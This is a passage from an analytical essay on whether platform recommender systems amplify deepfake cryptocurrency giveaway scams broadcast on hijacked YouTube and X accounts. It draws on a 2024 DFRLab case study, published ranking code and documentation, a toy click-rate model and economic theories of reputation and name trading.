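# Do recommender systems amplify AI-generated fraud on hijacked accounts?

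## Hijacked channels and the claim to be tested

Channel hijacking is the takeover of an established account on a video or social media platform without its owner's consent. Hijackers often use the channel for fraud, rebranding it as a well-known company and broadcasting a scam to its existing audience. On YouTube the company is often Tesla, and many of the broadcasts feature a deepfake of its chief executive, Elon Musk. A deepfake is synthetic video or audio in which a real person appears to say things they never said. The Record's *Scammers hijack YouTube channels to promote Elon Musk-themed crypto schemes* reports findings from researchers at the security firm Bitdefender, who named the technique "stream-jacking".

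Criminals hijack established YouTube channels even though new ones are free. One possible reason is that YouTube's recommender system gives an established channel a bigger audience and continues to do so after the takeover.

### The fake Tesla stream of June 2024

The fullest public record of a single broadcast is *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk*, published in September 2024 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The channel belonged to Champs Network, which published video game trailers and gameplay footage and had 420,000 subscribers. On June 18, 2024, whoever controlled the channel renamed it "Tesla", added Tesla's logo and banner, changed its handle to @Tesla_Event_Live24 and hid its more than 2,000 existing videos, leaving visitors only the livestream to watch. They missed the community tab, where old posts about games stayed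 up.

The stream showed a Tesla stage event, altered so that Musk seemed to be reading out an offer. The 200-second clip played on a loop. It promised "automatic doubling" to anyone who sent Bitcoin, Ethereum or Dogecoin to the addresses on a website, which viewers could reach through an on-screen QR code. DFRLab thought the script resembled the output of a language model, and the synthetic voice read section headings aloud, including "Closing Announcements". The website displayed a ticker of invented transactions. Only a moderator account named "Elon Musk" could post in the chat, and it claimed that viewers had already received more than 750 bitcoin.

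At 2:22 p.m. Eastern time, a fan on Champs Network's Discord server, a group chat for the channel's followers, warned the owner of an apparent hack. The stream ran until 9:33 p.m., restarting every two hours behind a countdown clock. DFRLab's staff found out about the stream around 6 p.m. because YouTube recommended it to one of them.

They then saved an image of the viewer count every minute, 223 images in all, and extracted the numbers with text-recognition software. The count peaked at 81,000 simultaneous viewers, but DFRLab doubted that figure because as many as 20,000 viewers arrived or left at once, which suggests that the operators were running bots. Faking a live audience is harder than faking likes or subscribers because each bot counts only while it stays connected, so DFRLab took the apparent use of bots as a sign of a competent operation with some money behind it.

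DFRLab traced $50,537.19, about $40,290 of it in Bitcoin. It dates the takings to a two-hour period, much shorter than the stream itself. The operators switched to new wallets along the way, so the total covers only the addresses that DFRLab identified.

Nobody has established whether the owner of Champs Network was a victim. Minutes after the stream ended, the old videos were back and the channel's description briefly read "Im Back..". The owner had brushed off the Discord warning, and when a commenter suggested that someone had hacked the channel, the owner replied "not a prob" with a smirking emoji. DFRLab also linked the "Elon Musk" chat account to a person who had joined the Champs Network Discord server, asked the owner for advice and left ten days before the broadcast. DFRLab acknowledges that none of this proves collusion. Three days after the broadcast, the same scam handle appeared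 on Leo-Kun, a stick-figure animation channel with more than 631,000 subscribers. Its owner publicly appealed to YouTube while moderators told fans to keep away from the stream. DFRLab guesses that the people behind the scam were not the channels' owners, though some owners may lend out a channel for a share of the proceeds. If the owner of Champs Network did that, the channel was not hijacked.

### How the stream could reach people

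A livestream is video that a channel broadcasts as it happens, usually with a chat beside it. The Champs Network stream was playing a loop, but the live format still suits countdowns and offers that are about to expire. To go live, a channel must be verified, which takes little more than a phone check, and must have had no livestreaming restrictions in the past 90 days, according to YouTube's *Get started with live streaming*. A new account can meet both conditions, so the right to broadcast cannot explain why an old account is valuable.

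Subscribers are a better candidate. YouTube puts a channel's new videos in its subscribers' feeds, notifies them of its highlights by default, and shows the word "Live" beside its name during a broadcast. Subscriptions stay with a channel when someone else takes it over. On June 18, some 420,000 people who had signed up for game trailers were subscribed to "Tesla" without having to agree to the change.

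The recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the videos each person sees, could also show the stream to people who had never heard of Champs Network. YouTube uses it on the homepage, in the "Up Next" list beside a video and in the feed of short clips. The system compares a viewer's habits with those of similar viewers, and its main inputs include what the person has watched, searched for, liked, disliked and subscribed to. The homepage relies mostly on watch history, while "Up Next" relies mostly on the video now playing. The recommendation to DFRLab's researcher shows that the system offered the stream to at least one person. It is weak evidence of anything more, because recommendations are personal and someone who investigates online deception may have an unusual watch history.

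A verification badge, the small tick beside a channel's name, is YouTube's confirmation that the channel is the official one of the creator, company or public figure it claims to represent. A channel needs 100,000 subscribers and two-step login to apply, and YouTube says the badge brings no extra features. Many viewers treat it as proof that a channel is genuine. YouTube's rules say a channel loses the badge and has to reapply if it changes its name, but not if it changes its handle. DFRLab still saw the tick next to the new name and does not explain why it remained. Perhaps the rule came later, or YouTube was slow to apply it.

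Giveaway scams are older than deepfakes. The victim sends cryptocurrency on the promise of getting a multiple back, usually double, and gets nothing. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reviewed nearly 7,000 reports of cryptocurrency investment scams from late 2020 and early 2021 and found that people had lost more than $2 million to Musk impersonators. By June 2024, deepfake versions were routine. Engadget's *Deepfakes of Elon Musk are pushing crypto giveaway scams on YouTube Live* covers another stream from that month, which ran for five hours, as the latest in a series.

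Deepfake giveaway scams are continuing. On November 17, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported in its *Consumer Protection Tuesday* that a Musk deepfake had promoted a fake Tesla giveaway to a livestream audience of more than 500,000. In about two hours, hundreds of Coinbase customers tried to send money, and the exchange blocked $4.7 million, or 91% of the total. *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* (Arntz, 2026) places the stream on YouTube but does not say whose channel carried it, so the channel may or may not have been hijacked.

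Champs Network, with 420,000 subscribers, was also much larger than the typical channel used for these scams. Bitdefender counted 1,190 channels that had carried them, with a median of 2,260 subscribers, according to Tech Wire Asia's *youtube live tv stream jacking attacks are on the rise* (2023). An advantage that Champs Network had may be slight or absent for a channel of the median size.

### The argument in four premises

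Two explanations of why criminals want old channels are already in circulation, and they differ. Bitdefender points to the subscribers: a large channel lets criminals push scams to the audience it already has. DFRLab suspects that scammers look for channels that meet the requirements for a livestream "to trend on YouTube", which is a point about ranking. Spelled out, the ranking explanation runs like this:

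1. A channel's past raises the reach of its next item, that is, the number of people to whom the platform shows it.
2. That benefit stays with the account, whoever controls it.
3. The platform does not recognise the takeover before the fraud goes out.
4. AI-generated fraud holds enough viewers that ranking does not demote it.

Conclusion: ranking gives the fraud an audience that a new account would not get.

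Amplification here means the extra audience that ranking gives a deepfake stream on a stolen channel, compared with the same stream, at the same hour and with the same bots, on an account opened last week. A raw difference in viewers would not be enough to establish it, because the stolen channel's subscribers also get notifications and its badge may persuade people to stay. If those advantages accounted for the whole difference, criminals would still have good reason to steal channels, but the claim that recommender systems amplify the fraud would be false.

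**A channel's past raises its reach** if YouTube would recommend the same video more widely from an established channel than from an empty one. This premise is false if YouTube ranks each upload only on its own performance, and its advice to creators comes close to saying that it does. YouTube tells them that the algorithm uses "fresh performance data for each individual video, rather than relying on ...". But it also warns that frequently posting videos that fail to resonate can, over time, affect a channel's overall performance, which is hard to reconcile with a system that ignores past results. A channel can also benefit from its past without having a score of its own, because the ranking uses viewers' subscriptions and watch histories, and an established channel appears in many of them.

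The benefit stays with the account unless something about the change of control reduces it. YouTube could reset a channel's standing when its name, subject and login location all change in an afternoon, or give the old record less weight. Either would make the premise false. The badge rule shows that YouTube has considered this for at least one privilege, and in the Champs Network case that privilege survived a change of name. Neither fact establishes how ranking treats a renamed channel's record.

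The premise that **the platform does not recognise the takeover in time** is the one most likely to have changed since 2024. *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on October 21, 2026 YouTube began automatically pausing uploads and livestreams on channels where it suspects an intruder. If the pause reliably comes before the broadcast, the argument fails from that date on. How often it does is unclear, and *Your YouTube feed might soon be free of fake Mr Beast* (Rao, 2026) notes that YouTube has not explained what it counts as "unusual activity". *Phishing campaign targets YouTube creators with cookie theft malware* (Google, 2021) reported that YouTube had detected and automatically recovered over 99% of hijacked channels, but that figure would also count a channel recovered the morning after a scam. If an owner lends out a channel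 by handing over the password, a system that looks for intruders may have nothing to find.

There are decent reasons to doubt the claim that AI-generated fraud holds its viewers. YouTube's ranking responds to whether people click on a video when they see it, how long they watch and whether they engage. Gaming fans might ignore a Tesla event, anyone who recognises the scam will leave within seconds, and even a believer has seen the whole clip after 200 seconds. If real viewers behave like that, ranking should push the stream down, and the claim is false. Bots complicate the test, because fake viewers who never leave could keep a stream's numbers up even if no real person found the deepfake convincing, in which case the numbers would not be due to the AI. A fair test would compare real people's watch times for these streams with those for the older scams that replayed genuine footage of Musk.

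Demotion also takes time. A stream demoted after half an hour has already benefited from the channel's record for that long, so poor viewer retention might reduce the extra audience without eliminating it.

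## How ranking systems use a channel's past

A channel's past can help its next broadcast in four ways. It can unlock features that a new account lacks. It can supply data to the model that predicts how viewers will respond to a video. It brings an audience, because subscriptions, watch histories and notification settings stay with the channel. And it gives viewers cues for judging the channel, such as a badge or a large subscriber count. Features alone do not bring viewers to a stream, so the claim that ranking amplifies fraud on stolen channels depends mostly on the prediction model and the existing audience.

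### Features a channel has to earn

YouTube's *Get access to intermediate and advanced features* defines "channel history" as a record of the channel's activity, such as uploads, livestreams and audience engagement, together with personal data from the Google account behind the channel. That data covers when and how someone created the account, how often they use it and how they connect to Google's services. Most active channels have enough history to get what YouTube calls advanced features. A channel can lose those features for scamming people or impersonating someone. An active channel that keeps to the rules can usually rebuild its history within two months.

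Some of these features on YouTube's list would be useful to a fraudster, including clickable links in video descriptions, pinned comments and the ability to embed a livestream on another website, which might suit a fake giveaway page. Advanced channels also have a higher daily limit on livestreams. The list does not include the limits, but a broadcast that restarts every two hours, as the Champs Network one did, would quickly use up a small allowance.

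Scammers can work around most of these restrictions. The Champs Network stream put a QR code on the screen, which works like a clickable link, and its operators controlled the chat, so they hardly needed a pinned comment. A new account can also skip the wait by submitting an identity document or a short video of its owner. YouTube usually reviews these within 24 hours, but it does not offer the option to everyone, and a criminal would presumably want to use somebody else's documents. Stealing a channel therefore saves some trouble, but this does little to explain why a stolen channel would draw more viewers.

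The definition includes how the owner connects to Google's services, so a hijacker's login from an unfamiliar place could in principle count against a channel's history immediately. YouTube does not explain whether it does.

### The audience that comes with the account

Notifications and the subscription feed can reach subscribers with little help from ranking, but the homepage depends on it. YouTube tells creators that the choice of videos there depends partly on how often a viewer watches a channel or topic. Someone who watched Champs Network every week was therefore more likely to see "Tesla" on their homepage than an identical stream from a week-old account. The extra viewers gained this way come from ranking based on the channel's past.

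If enough of the channel's regular viewers click on the stream, YouTube may also recommend it to people with similar habits who have never heard of the channel. A new account has no regular viewers whose clicks could start this process.

A channel's subscriber count can badly overstate how many of its old viewers still watch. YouTube points out that viewers subscribe to dozens of channels on average and often no longer watch some of them. The homepage would have favored the Champs Network stream mainly for subscribers who had watched the channel recently.

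However, an idle channel may hold its value better than expected. YouTube studied thousands of channels that had taken a break from uploading and found no correlation between the length of the break and the change in views, though it warns that an audience can take a while to "warm up" again. These creators presumably returned with the kind of videos their viewers already liked, so a hijacker who instead posts about a car company and a cryptocurrency offer may do worse.

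The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, code that X released on August 13, 2026 multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account. All else being equal, a post from a hijacked account therefore scores a third higher with the account's followers than the same post from an account they don't follow. If an account has no followers, the reduction applies to its posts for every user.

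*X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X also began giving priority to posts from mutual followers, people who follow each other. Someone who steals an ordinary person's account inherits that person's mutual followers. The change probably helps a thief less with a celebrity's account, because celebrities follow few of their fans back.

### Whether YouTube and TikTok score the channel itself

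A stolen channel's existing audience can explain why it does well with people who already watch it, but doesn't directly explain why it is recommended to strangers. For the channel's past to directly affect those recommendations, the ranking model would need to apply some general measure of the channel, such as its average results across all viewers, to people with no connection to it.

YouTube comes close to denying that it uses a channel's past to rank videos. It says that the algorithm uses fresh data for each video, and it tells creators that its systems "rely more on video and audience-level signals" when choosing recommendations. It does not specify what they rely on less. The natural reading is channel-level signals, which would mean that the systems still use them to some extent. YouTube also describes likes and dislikes as only some of the hundreds of signals it uses for ranking,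 and it has not published the full list.

YouTube's warning that frequent weak uploads can hurt a channel over time could also be true without a channel score. YouTube explains elsewhere that a channel's overall views can decline when viewers stop watching most of the channel's videos that it recommends to them. Each of those viewers' watch histories then contains a series of ignored videos from the channel. With enough such histories, the channel's reach falls, even if YouTube stores no score for the channel itself.

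YouTube groups the signals it describes for individual videos under appeal, engagement and satisfaction, all of which require viewers. When a stream has just begun, YouTube has no such data but must still choose who sees it, which engineers call the cold-start problem. The title, the topic and each viewer's history with the channel can help. A channel-wide average would be a sensible addition and easy to compute, since a channel whose last fifty videos did well will probably do well with the next one, but YouTube has not disclosed whether it uses one.

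TikTok's denial is more explicit. TikTok (2020) told users that neither an account's follower count nor its previous successes are "direct factors" in recommendations, and TikTok (2023) repeated the sentence word for word. In that sentence, TikTok also acknowledges that videos from accounts with more followers are likely to get more views, because those accounts have built up a larger base.

A later explainer, *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, is consistent with this. It lists inputs about the viewer, including the videos they recently watched, finished, liked or skipped and their "follow relationships". It also lists inputs about the video, including its length, soundtrack, hashtags, time of posting and its author's language setting. The author's track record is not on the list, but TikTok says the list is not exhaustive. The explainer does describe at least one rule that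 depends on the account, which is that TikTok does not recommend videos from accounts whose owners are under 16.

The word "direct" also leaves open the possibility that past hits affect ranking indirectly. TikTok's system predicts, among other things, how likely a viewer is to follow a video's author or look at their profile. A machine learning model could improve those predictions by learning which authors tend to gain followers, even if TikTok never gave it past hits as an explicit input.

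### Tweepcred, Twitter's reputation score

Twitter did score accounts directly. On March 31, 2023, it published part of the code behind its "For You" feed, including a component called Tweepcred that calculates a reputation for each user. In September 2025, X's README file for the code still described Tweepcred as a PageRank algorithm. Years before the release, Search Engine Land reported that Twitter co-founder Ev Williams had told a conference that the company kept a hidden reputation score for every user. He said Twitter had struggled over whether to make it public, and agreed with his interviewer that people would game it.

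PageRank is the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. It counts a link to a page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves score highly. With accounts in place of pages and follows in place of links, the textbook formula for the score R of account i is:

R(i) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ R(j) / L(j)

The sum runs over every account j that follows i. L(j) is the number of accounts that j follows, N is the total number of accounts, and d is a constant, usually 0.85, which leaves every account with a small minimum score. Since each score depends on other scores, the program starts by giving every account the same score and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

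Dividing by L(j) splits an account's influence among everyone it follows. For example, a respected account with a score of 10 that follows 50 people contributes 0.2 to each, before the multiplication by d. A bot with a score of 0.01 that follows 1,000 accounts contributes 0.00001 to each. It would take 20,000 such bots to match the respected follower, so the score is much harder to fake than a follower count.

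Twitter adjusted the basic method. In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, pashanomics found a penalty that divides an account's score by between 1 and 50 if it follows more than 2,500 others but has few followers, a pattern fairly typical of spam accounts. *Reference & Glossary*, an independent guide to the code, describes a roughly 100-fold bonus for verified accounts and a filter that removes accounts whose Tweepcred falls below a threshold.

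This helps hijackers because the score depends on who follows the account, which a new name or owner does not change. The score falls only as respected followers leave or lose standing. A newly registered account with no followers starts near the minimum and may not reach the threshold that a stolen account has already passed.

It is harder to establish how much the score helped above the threshold. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) noted that the published code lacked key parameters, model weights and data, so outsiders could not reproduce the rankings. He wrote that when a tweet had no engagement yet, the main ranking model used its author, the author's network, its text and thousands of other signals to predict how people would respond. As likes and replies came in, they outweighed everything else. An author's past therefore counted most when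 a post was new, at least in 2023.

### What X kept in its 2026 code

X published a different system in a new repository on January 20, 2026 and has updated it since, notably on May 15 and August 13. Its new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from the Grok-1 language model. Phoenix uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how likely the user is to respond to a post in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score.

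In the README for the May release, X (2026) wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" (inputs that people design, such as Tweepcred) and most heuristics. The README's description of the system does not include Tweepcred or any other reputation score. But parts of the system still depend on the author. It collects posts from followed accounts separately and adjusts the scores of posts from everyone else. It also fetches each author's username and verification status, and the May update added mutual-follow scores and engagement counts.

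Some marketing newsletters describe the system differently. roo (2026) claimed that a new Tweepcred score from 0 to 100 now determines whether a post is eligible for wide distribution, though the same article quotes X as saying it has no manual feature engineering. PPC Land (2026) repeated a claim from the technology site VentureBeat that paying accounts can score up to 100 and others no more than 55. The May README describes neither mechanism. X withheld its weights from the January release, as another PPC Land (2026) article pointed out, so commentators had to guess at a good deal.

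The README is better evidence than the newsletters, but it does not prove that Tweepcred is gone. The May code was entirely Rust and Python. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that by August about 24% of the repository was in Scala, the language of much of Twitter's 2023 code. Antipov reports that the August additions included SimClusters, a component of that older code that groups users into communities. If SimClusters was still running in production when it was missing from the May repository, Tweepcred could also be running without appearing in the published code.

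In a statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), X presented the August release as a way for people to find out whether the platform limits their reach. The release contained the actual weights: 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing the post by copying its link. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for a predicted click on "Not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. X's developers explained that reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a large weight to have any influence.

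These weights apply to predictions, which an account's past could influence. A post with a 2% chance of a like gains 0.01 in score from that prediction. If the model puts the chance of a report at one in 100,000, the post loses about 0.002 and keeps most of that gain. If the model puts it at one in 1,000, the post loses 0.234, more than twenty times the gain. For a scam, the higher estimate might be closer to the truth, but a model with data on years of harmless posts from the same account could easily start nearer the lower one.

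The code does not show whether Phoenix does this. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, lists Phoenix's trained weights among the omissions, along with the data on who follows whom and the method of building each user's action history. A neural network that receives the identity of a post's author can learn that the author's posts usually get a good response without any engineer writing a reputation score, and that knowledge would be stored in the trained weights. So X may have removed the visible version of account reputation and kept a version that nobody, perhaps including X, can easily inspect. Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code still combined 22 predicted actions in a sum that engineers tune by hand, but that sum is applied only after the predictions are made.

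Another of X's rules makes it harder for an account's own followers to correct the ranking. According to Antipov, a negative reaction affects ranking only if the user came across the post in their home feed. X intends this to stop groups from burying a post by sharing the link in a chat and reporting it together. Reports from fans who learn about a takeover on Discord would also carry little weight in the ranking, though they might still alert X's moderators.

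The August code also helps new authors, which narrows the difference between a stolen account and a fresh one. A "New-Author Boost" lifts recent posts with few views to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. The published settings limit it to authors with up to 1,000 followers and posts with up to 1,000 views that are less than 24 hours old, although some of these limits vary with X's experiments. A scammer's newly opened account might qualify, while a stolen account with 400,000 followers would not. The boost ends quickly, but a post that does well no longer needs it.

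X's safety labels include one for compromised accounts, which gives it another way to cancel an account's advantage. Some of X's labels hide a post from people who don't follow the author but leave it visible to followers. With that kind of label, a hijacked account would no longer be recommended, but its followers could still see its posts.

### Badges and subscriber counts as signs to viewers

A badge can affect ranking even if the ranking system doesn't use it as an input. If the tick beside "Tesla" persuades more people to click on a video, YouTube records better appeal and recommends the video more. A large subscriber count could have the same effect. The channel's past would then raise the video's reach even if the system responded only to clicks on that video, as YouTube describes.

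A stolen channel's badge complicates the comparison with a new account. Suppose YouTube's ranking ignored channel history, and the stolen channel still got twice as many recommendations because its badge attracted twice as many clicks. Ranking would then have amplified the fraud, but changing the ranking formula would achieve little. The remedy would be to enforce the rule that a renamed channel loses its badge.

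Twitter's ranking formula did take the badge into account. Messing found in the 2023 code that a subscription to Twitter Blue, which came with a badge, could double a post's score among people who did not follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. pashanomics found the same multipliers. A thief who took over a subscribed account got both the multiplier and the visible badge. A fraudster with a new account could have bought the same boost by subscribing, so this advantage did not depend on a good record.

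### How quickly an old record loses its influence

Messing's description of a new tweet suggests a simple way to think about borrowed credit. The ranking begins with an expectation from the author's past and revises it as results come in. The model below is an illustration and is no platform's own. It estimates how often people will click on an item:

estimate = (n0 × channel average + n × observed rate) / (n0 + n)

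Here n is the number of impressions so far, where an impression is one display of the item to one person. The observed rate is the share of those impressions that led to a click, and the channel average is the same rate for the channel's earlier items. n0 sets the weight of the channel average, so with n0 = 1,000, the average counts as much as 1,000 impressions of the new item.

Suppose an established channel has an average click rate of 8% and the system assumes 2% for a new one. The same scam clip appears on both channels, and people click on it 3% of the time.

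| Impressions so far | Estimate on the established channel | Estimate on the new channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The system initially predicts four times as many clicks for the same clip on the established channel as on the new one. After 1,000 impressions the gap has halved, and after 100,000 it has almost disappeared. Part of the gap comes from the system's conservative estimates for new channels, which leave its prediction for this one too low for a while.

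Suppose the other videos competing for a place on the homepage have an estimate of 4%, and the clip appears only while its own estimate is higher. The clip never appears if it is on the new channel, but on the established channel its estimate stays above 4% for the first 4,000 impressions, which produce 120 viewers at a click rate of 3%. The amplification in this example is therefore 120 viewers, far fewer than the tens of thousands that the Champs Network stream displayed.

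The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If n0 is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the clip gets 400,000 impressions and 12,000 viewers before it drops out. The clip also lasts longer against weaker competition. With n0 at 1,000 and the rivals at 3.1%, it lasts for 49,000 impressions, because the system needs much more data to tell it apart from videos that are only slightly better. No platform publishes its equivalent of n0, so the documents don't show whether a channel's past brings the clip a hundred viewers or ten thousand.

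In the model, the credit an item borrows from its channel's past matters most when the item is new. That helps livestream scams because they make their money quickly, in about two hours in the Champs Network case. An ordinary video can recover from a slow start and find its audience over several months, but a scam that starts slowly may be offline before the ranking catches up, particularly now that YouTube has begun to pause uploads on channels it suspects of a takeover. A stolen account lets a scam skip the slow start it would face on a new account.

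In this model, the channel's average loses weight as a stream collects impressions, regardless of how much time has passed. A busy homepage could show a stream 10,000 times in a few minutes, and by then the average would have lost most of its weight. Scammers may be able to get around this by restarting the broadcast. If YouTube treats each restart as a new item, the impression count n returns to zero and the channel's average counts in full again, although it would by then include the previous broadcast's poor results. Reputation theorists have studied how quickly a score should discount past behavior. Discounting it quickly would help here, because the scam would soon outweigh years of good videos.

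Bots could partly substitute for a channel's good record. If fake viewers push the observed rate to 6%, the clip beats rivals at 4% without help from the channel's average, because the formula counts fake viewers as real. A new account could use the same bots, but its estimate would start at 2%, and the system would have to show the clip before it could revise that estimate. After a thousand impressions at 6%, the new channel's estimate would reach exactly 4%, whereas the stolen channel's would have been above 4% from the start.

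## Why reputation theory expects good records to be exploited

The click-rate model above credits a channel's average to the channel, regardless of who is running it. Economists and computer scientists were asking whether that kind of credit should survive a change of control before YouTube existed. Their work cannot establish how YouTube ranks a stolen channel, but it explains why rewarding good records makes accounts worth stealing, and when the reward continues after the person who earned it loses control.

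### What a reputation system does

*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) defines a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behavior. Its main example is eBay, where the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and each user's running total appeared beside their screen name. The total helped buyers guess how a seller would behave. Strangers who never expect to deal with each other again are tempted to "hit and run", and the total gave sellers a reason not to, because a bad rating would put off later buyers.

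On a video platform, views, watch time and user reports work much like ratings. They affect which channels get features and recommendations, so creators have something to lose if they break the rules.

Resnick and colleagues list three things a reputation system needs. Participants must stay long enough to care about future dealings, someone must record and share feedback about current ones, and people must use that feedback when they decide whom to trust. After a takeover, the platform still records feedback and viewers still rely on it, but the hijacker expects to lose the account within the day, even if the channel is ten years old, and so has no reason to protect its reputation. Any penalty falls on the owner, who did nothing wrong and cannot stop the stream.

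### Why newcomers start with little credit

A bad reputation does little to deter cheating if people can start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem with a game. In each round, a large group of players meets in random pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

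When nobody can change names, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperating with everybody else. This fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating after the first offense, but then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, ends cooperation for the whole group.

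One arrangement that survives mistakes is for veterans with clean records to cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers put up with it because they will be veterans in the next round. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the group is large and mistakes are rare but do happen, no other equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) does much better. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a consequence of free names that rules cannot remove. In practice, newcomers may be treated less harshly. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's check to clear before sending the goods, and people who traded cards for the game *Magic* online expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first.

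Their formula also gives the size of the dues. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, so that an average player stays for ten, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, which is just enough to remove any gain from cheating. An honest player then earns about 9.5 points over ten rounds, dues included. A player who cheats every partner and takes a new name after every round earns about the same, because veterans so often cheat them as a newcomer.

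Players in this game can abandon a name but cannot take somebody else's. If a thief could use a different veteran's name in every round, each partner would cooperate and the thief would cheat them all, earning 20 points in ten rounds, more than twice what anyone else earns. The thief skips the dues that hold other cheats back, so a stolen name is worth more when the dues are higher.

On YouTube, the dues include the wait for advanced features and the smaller reach of a channel with no audience yet. YouTube may not intend that smaller reach as a deterrent, but it works as one against a scammer whose last account was just closed. X's boost for new authors lowers the dues, which makes it easier for a banned scammer to return but also reduces the advantage of stealing an account.

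Friedman and Resnick considered other ways to deter people from starting over. A platform could charge an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to stop rich cheats would keep out poor honest users. It could also require a bond that users forfeit for bad behavior. They preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonym. A trusted intermediary certifies one name per person for each community, using encryption so that it never learns which name belongs to whom. Users can then trust newcomers from the start, because nobody can come back under a second certified name.

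These remedies fail against account theft, because the owner has already paid the entry fee and would be the one to forfeit the bond. The once-in-a-lifetime name can also be stolen. Its holder proves ownership with a private encryption key, so anyone who copies the key can pass as the holder. The name might even encourage theft, since a banned scammer would have no other way to return.

### Names that change hands

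Friedman and Resnick assume that each name belongs to one person for as long as it is in use. Tadelis (1999) dropped that assumption in *What's in a Name?*. In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past performance, and customers cannot see when the firm changes owners. He showed that these conditions guarantee an active market for names. A departing owner can sell a good name, and a newcomer may prefer buying it to starting with no record.

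He also showed that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would treat a good name as proof of quality and pay accordingly, so bad firms would want to buy one too. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but that better firms still cannot use the market for names to set themselves apart. In these models, a good name is still some evidence of quality, but weaker evidence than it would be if names could not be sold.

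In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (1998 working paper, published 2001), Mailath and Samuelson asked which firms value a good reputation most. In their model, "competent" firms can choose between high and low quality, while "inept" firms can produce only low quality. Customers get imperfect evidence of quality. When a firm leaves the market, potential replacements compete to buy its reputation. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they hope to build into a good one. Inept firms find it profitable to buy a good reputation and deplete it, or to buy a low one.

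A hijacker resembles the inept firm that buys a high reputation, except that the hijacker uses it up in an evening. The comparison is weaker for the choice of channel, because buyers choose a name and bid for it, whereas thieves take the channels they can get into. Scammers have used both large channels, such as Champs Network, and the many small ones in Bitdefender's count. The small median channel size may only reflect which owners are easiest to fool.

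In a companion paper, *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be*, Mailath and Samuelson (1998) identify the key ingredient of their theory as the constant possibility that an inept firm has replaced a competent one. If customers ruled that out, years of good service would make them certain of the firm's quality, and they would blame a bad month on bad luck, so the firm could slack off. Because replacement is possible, a competent firm has to keep proving that it has not been replaced. In this model, a ten-year record would be good evidence about the person who built it but much weaker evidence that this person is still in charge.

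### Which assumptions hold for theft

Tadelis's result depends on customers not seeing that a name has a new owner. Hijackers usually change the displayed name and keep the account, so the account corresponds to the "name" in his model. Somebody who found the Champs Network stream through a recommendation had little reason to suspect that "Tesla" had been a gaming channel that morning, so the assumption holds for most strangers. Attentive fans could see the change, so it fails for them. YouTube was in the best position to notice, because it processes both the new name and the login. Whether the assumption holds for ranking depends on whether YouTube uses that information.

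Customers in these models also know that names change hands, so they trust good names a little less. This matters only if theft is common. If thieves controlled one in 10,000 channels with good records (an invented figure), viewers would still have good reason to trust such channels. Stolen channels therefore keep their value while takeovers are rare. A large wave of thefts would eventually lead people to distrust old accounts, including honest ones.

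A channel with a better reputation costs more to buy. The price may not keep bad buyers out, but it does make them pay for the reputation they use up. A thief spends only what it takes to break in, which need not be more for a channel with a better record. A fraud that would never earn back the purchase price of a large channel can therefore still be profitable on a stolen one.

Sales of names may do some good, because an owner who plans to sell has a reason to keep the record clean until the end. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, starts from the problem that people close to retirement have little reason to protect their reputations, and studies how a market for names affects their effort. But Filipovich (2000) found that in several economies with a finite number of generations, trade in names did not improve what buyers received and could make it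 worse. Theft gives the owner no payment, and the risk of losing the account can only make a good record less worth building.

The models of trade fit best when an owner lends out a channel for a share of the revenue, as DFRLab suspected some owners do. The owner consents and gets paid, and viewers don't know that someone else is running the channel.

### Behaving well in order to cheat later

Security researchers call it an on-off attack, or traitor attack, when an account behaves well until people trust it and then cheats. The attacker may go back to behaving well until the account's reputation score recovers, then cheat again.

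Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail observe that someone with a good reputation can cash it in through a single large fraud.

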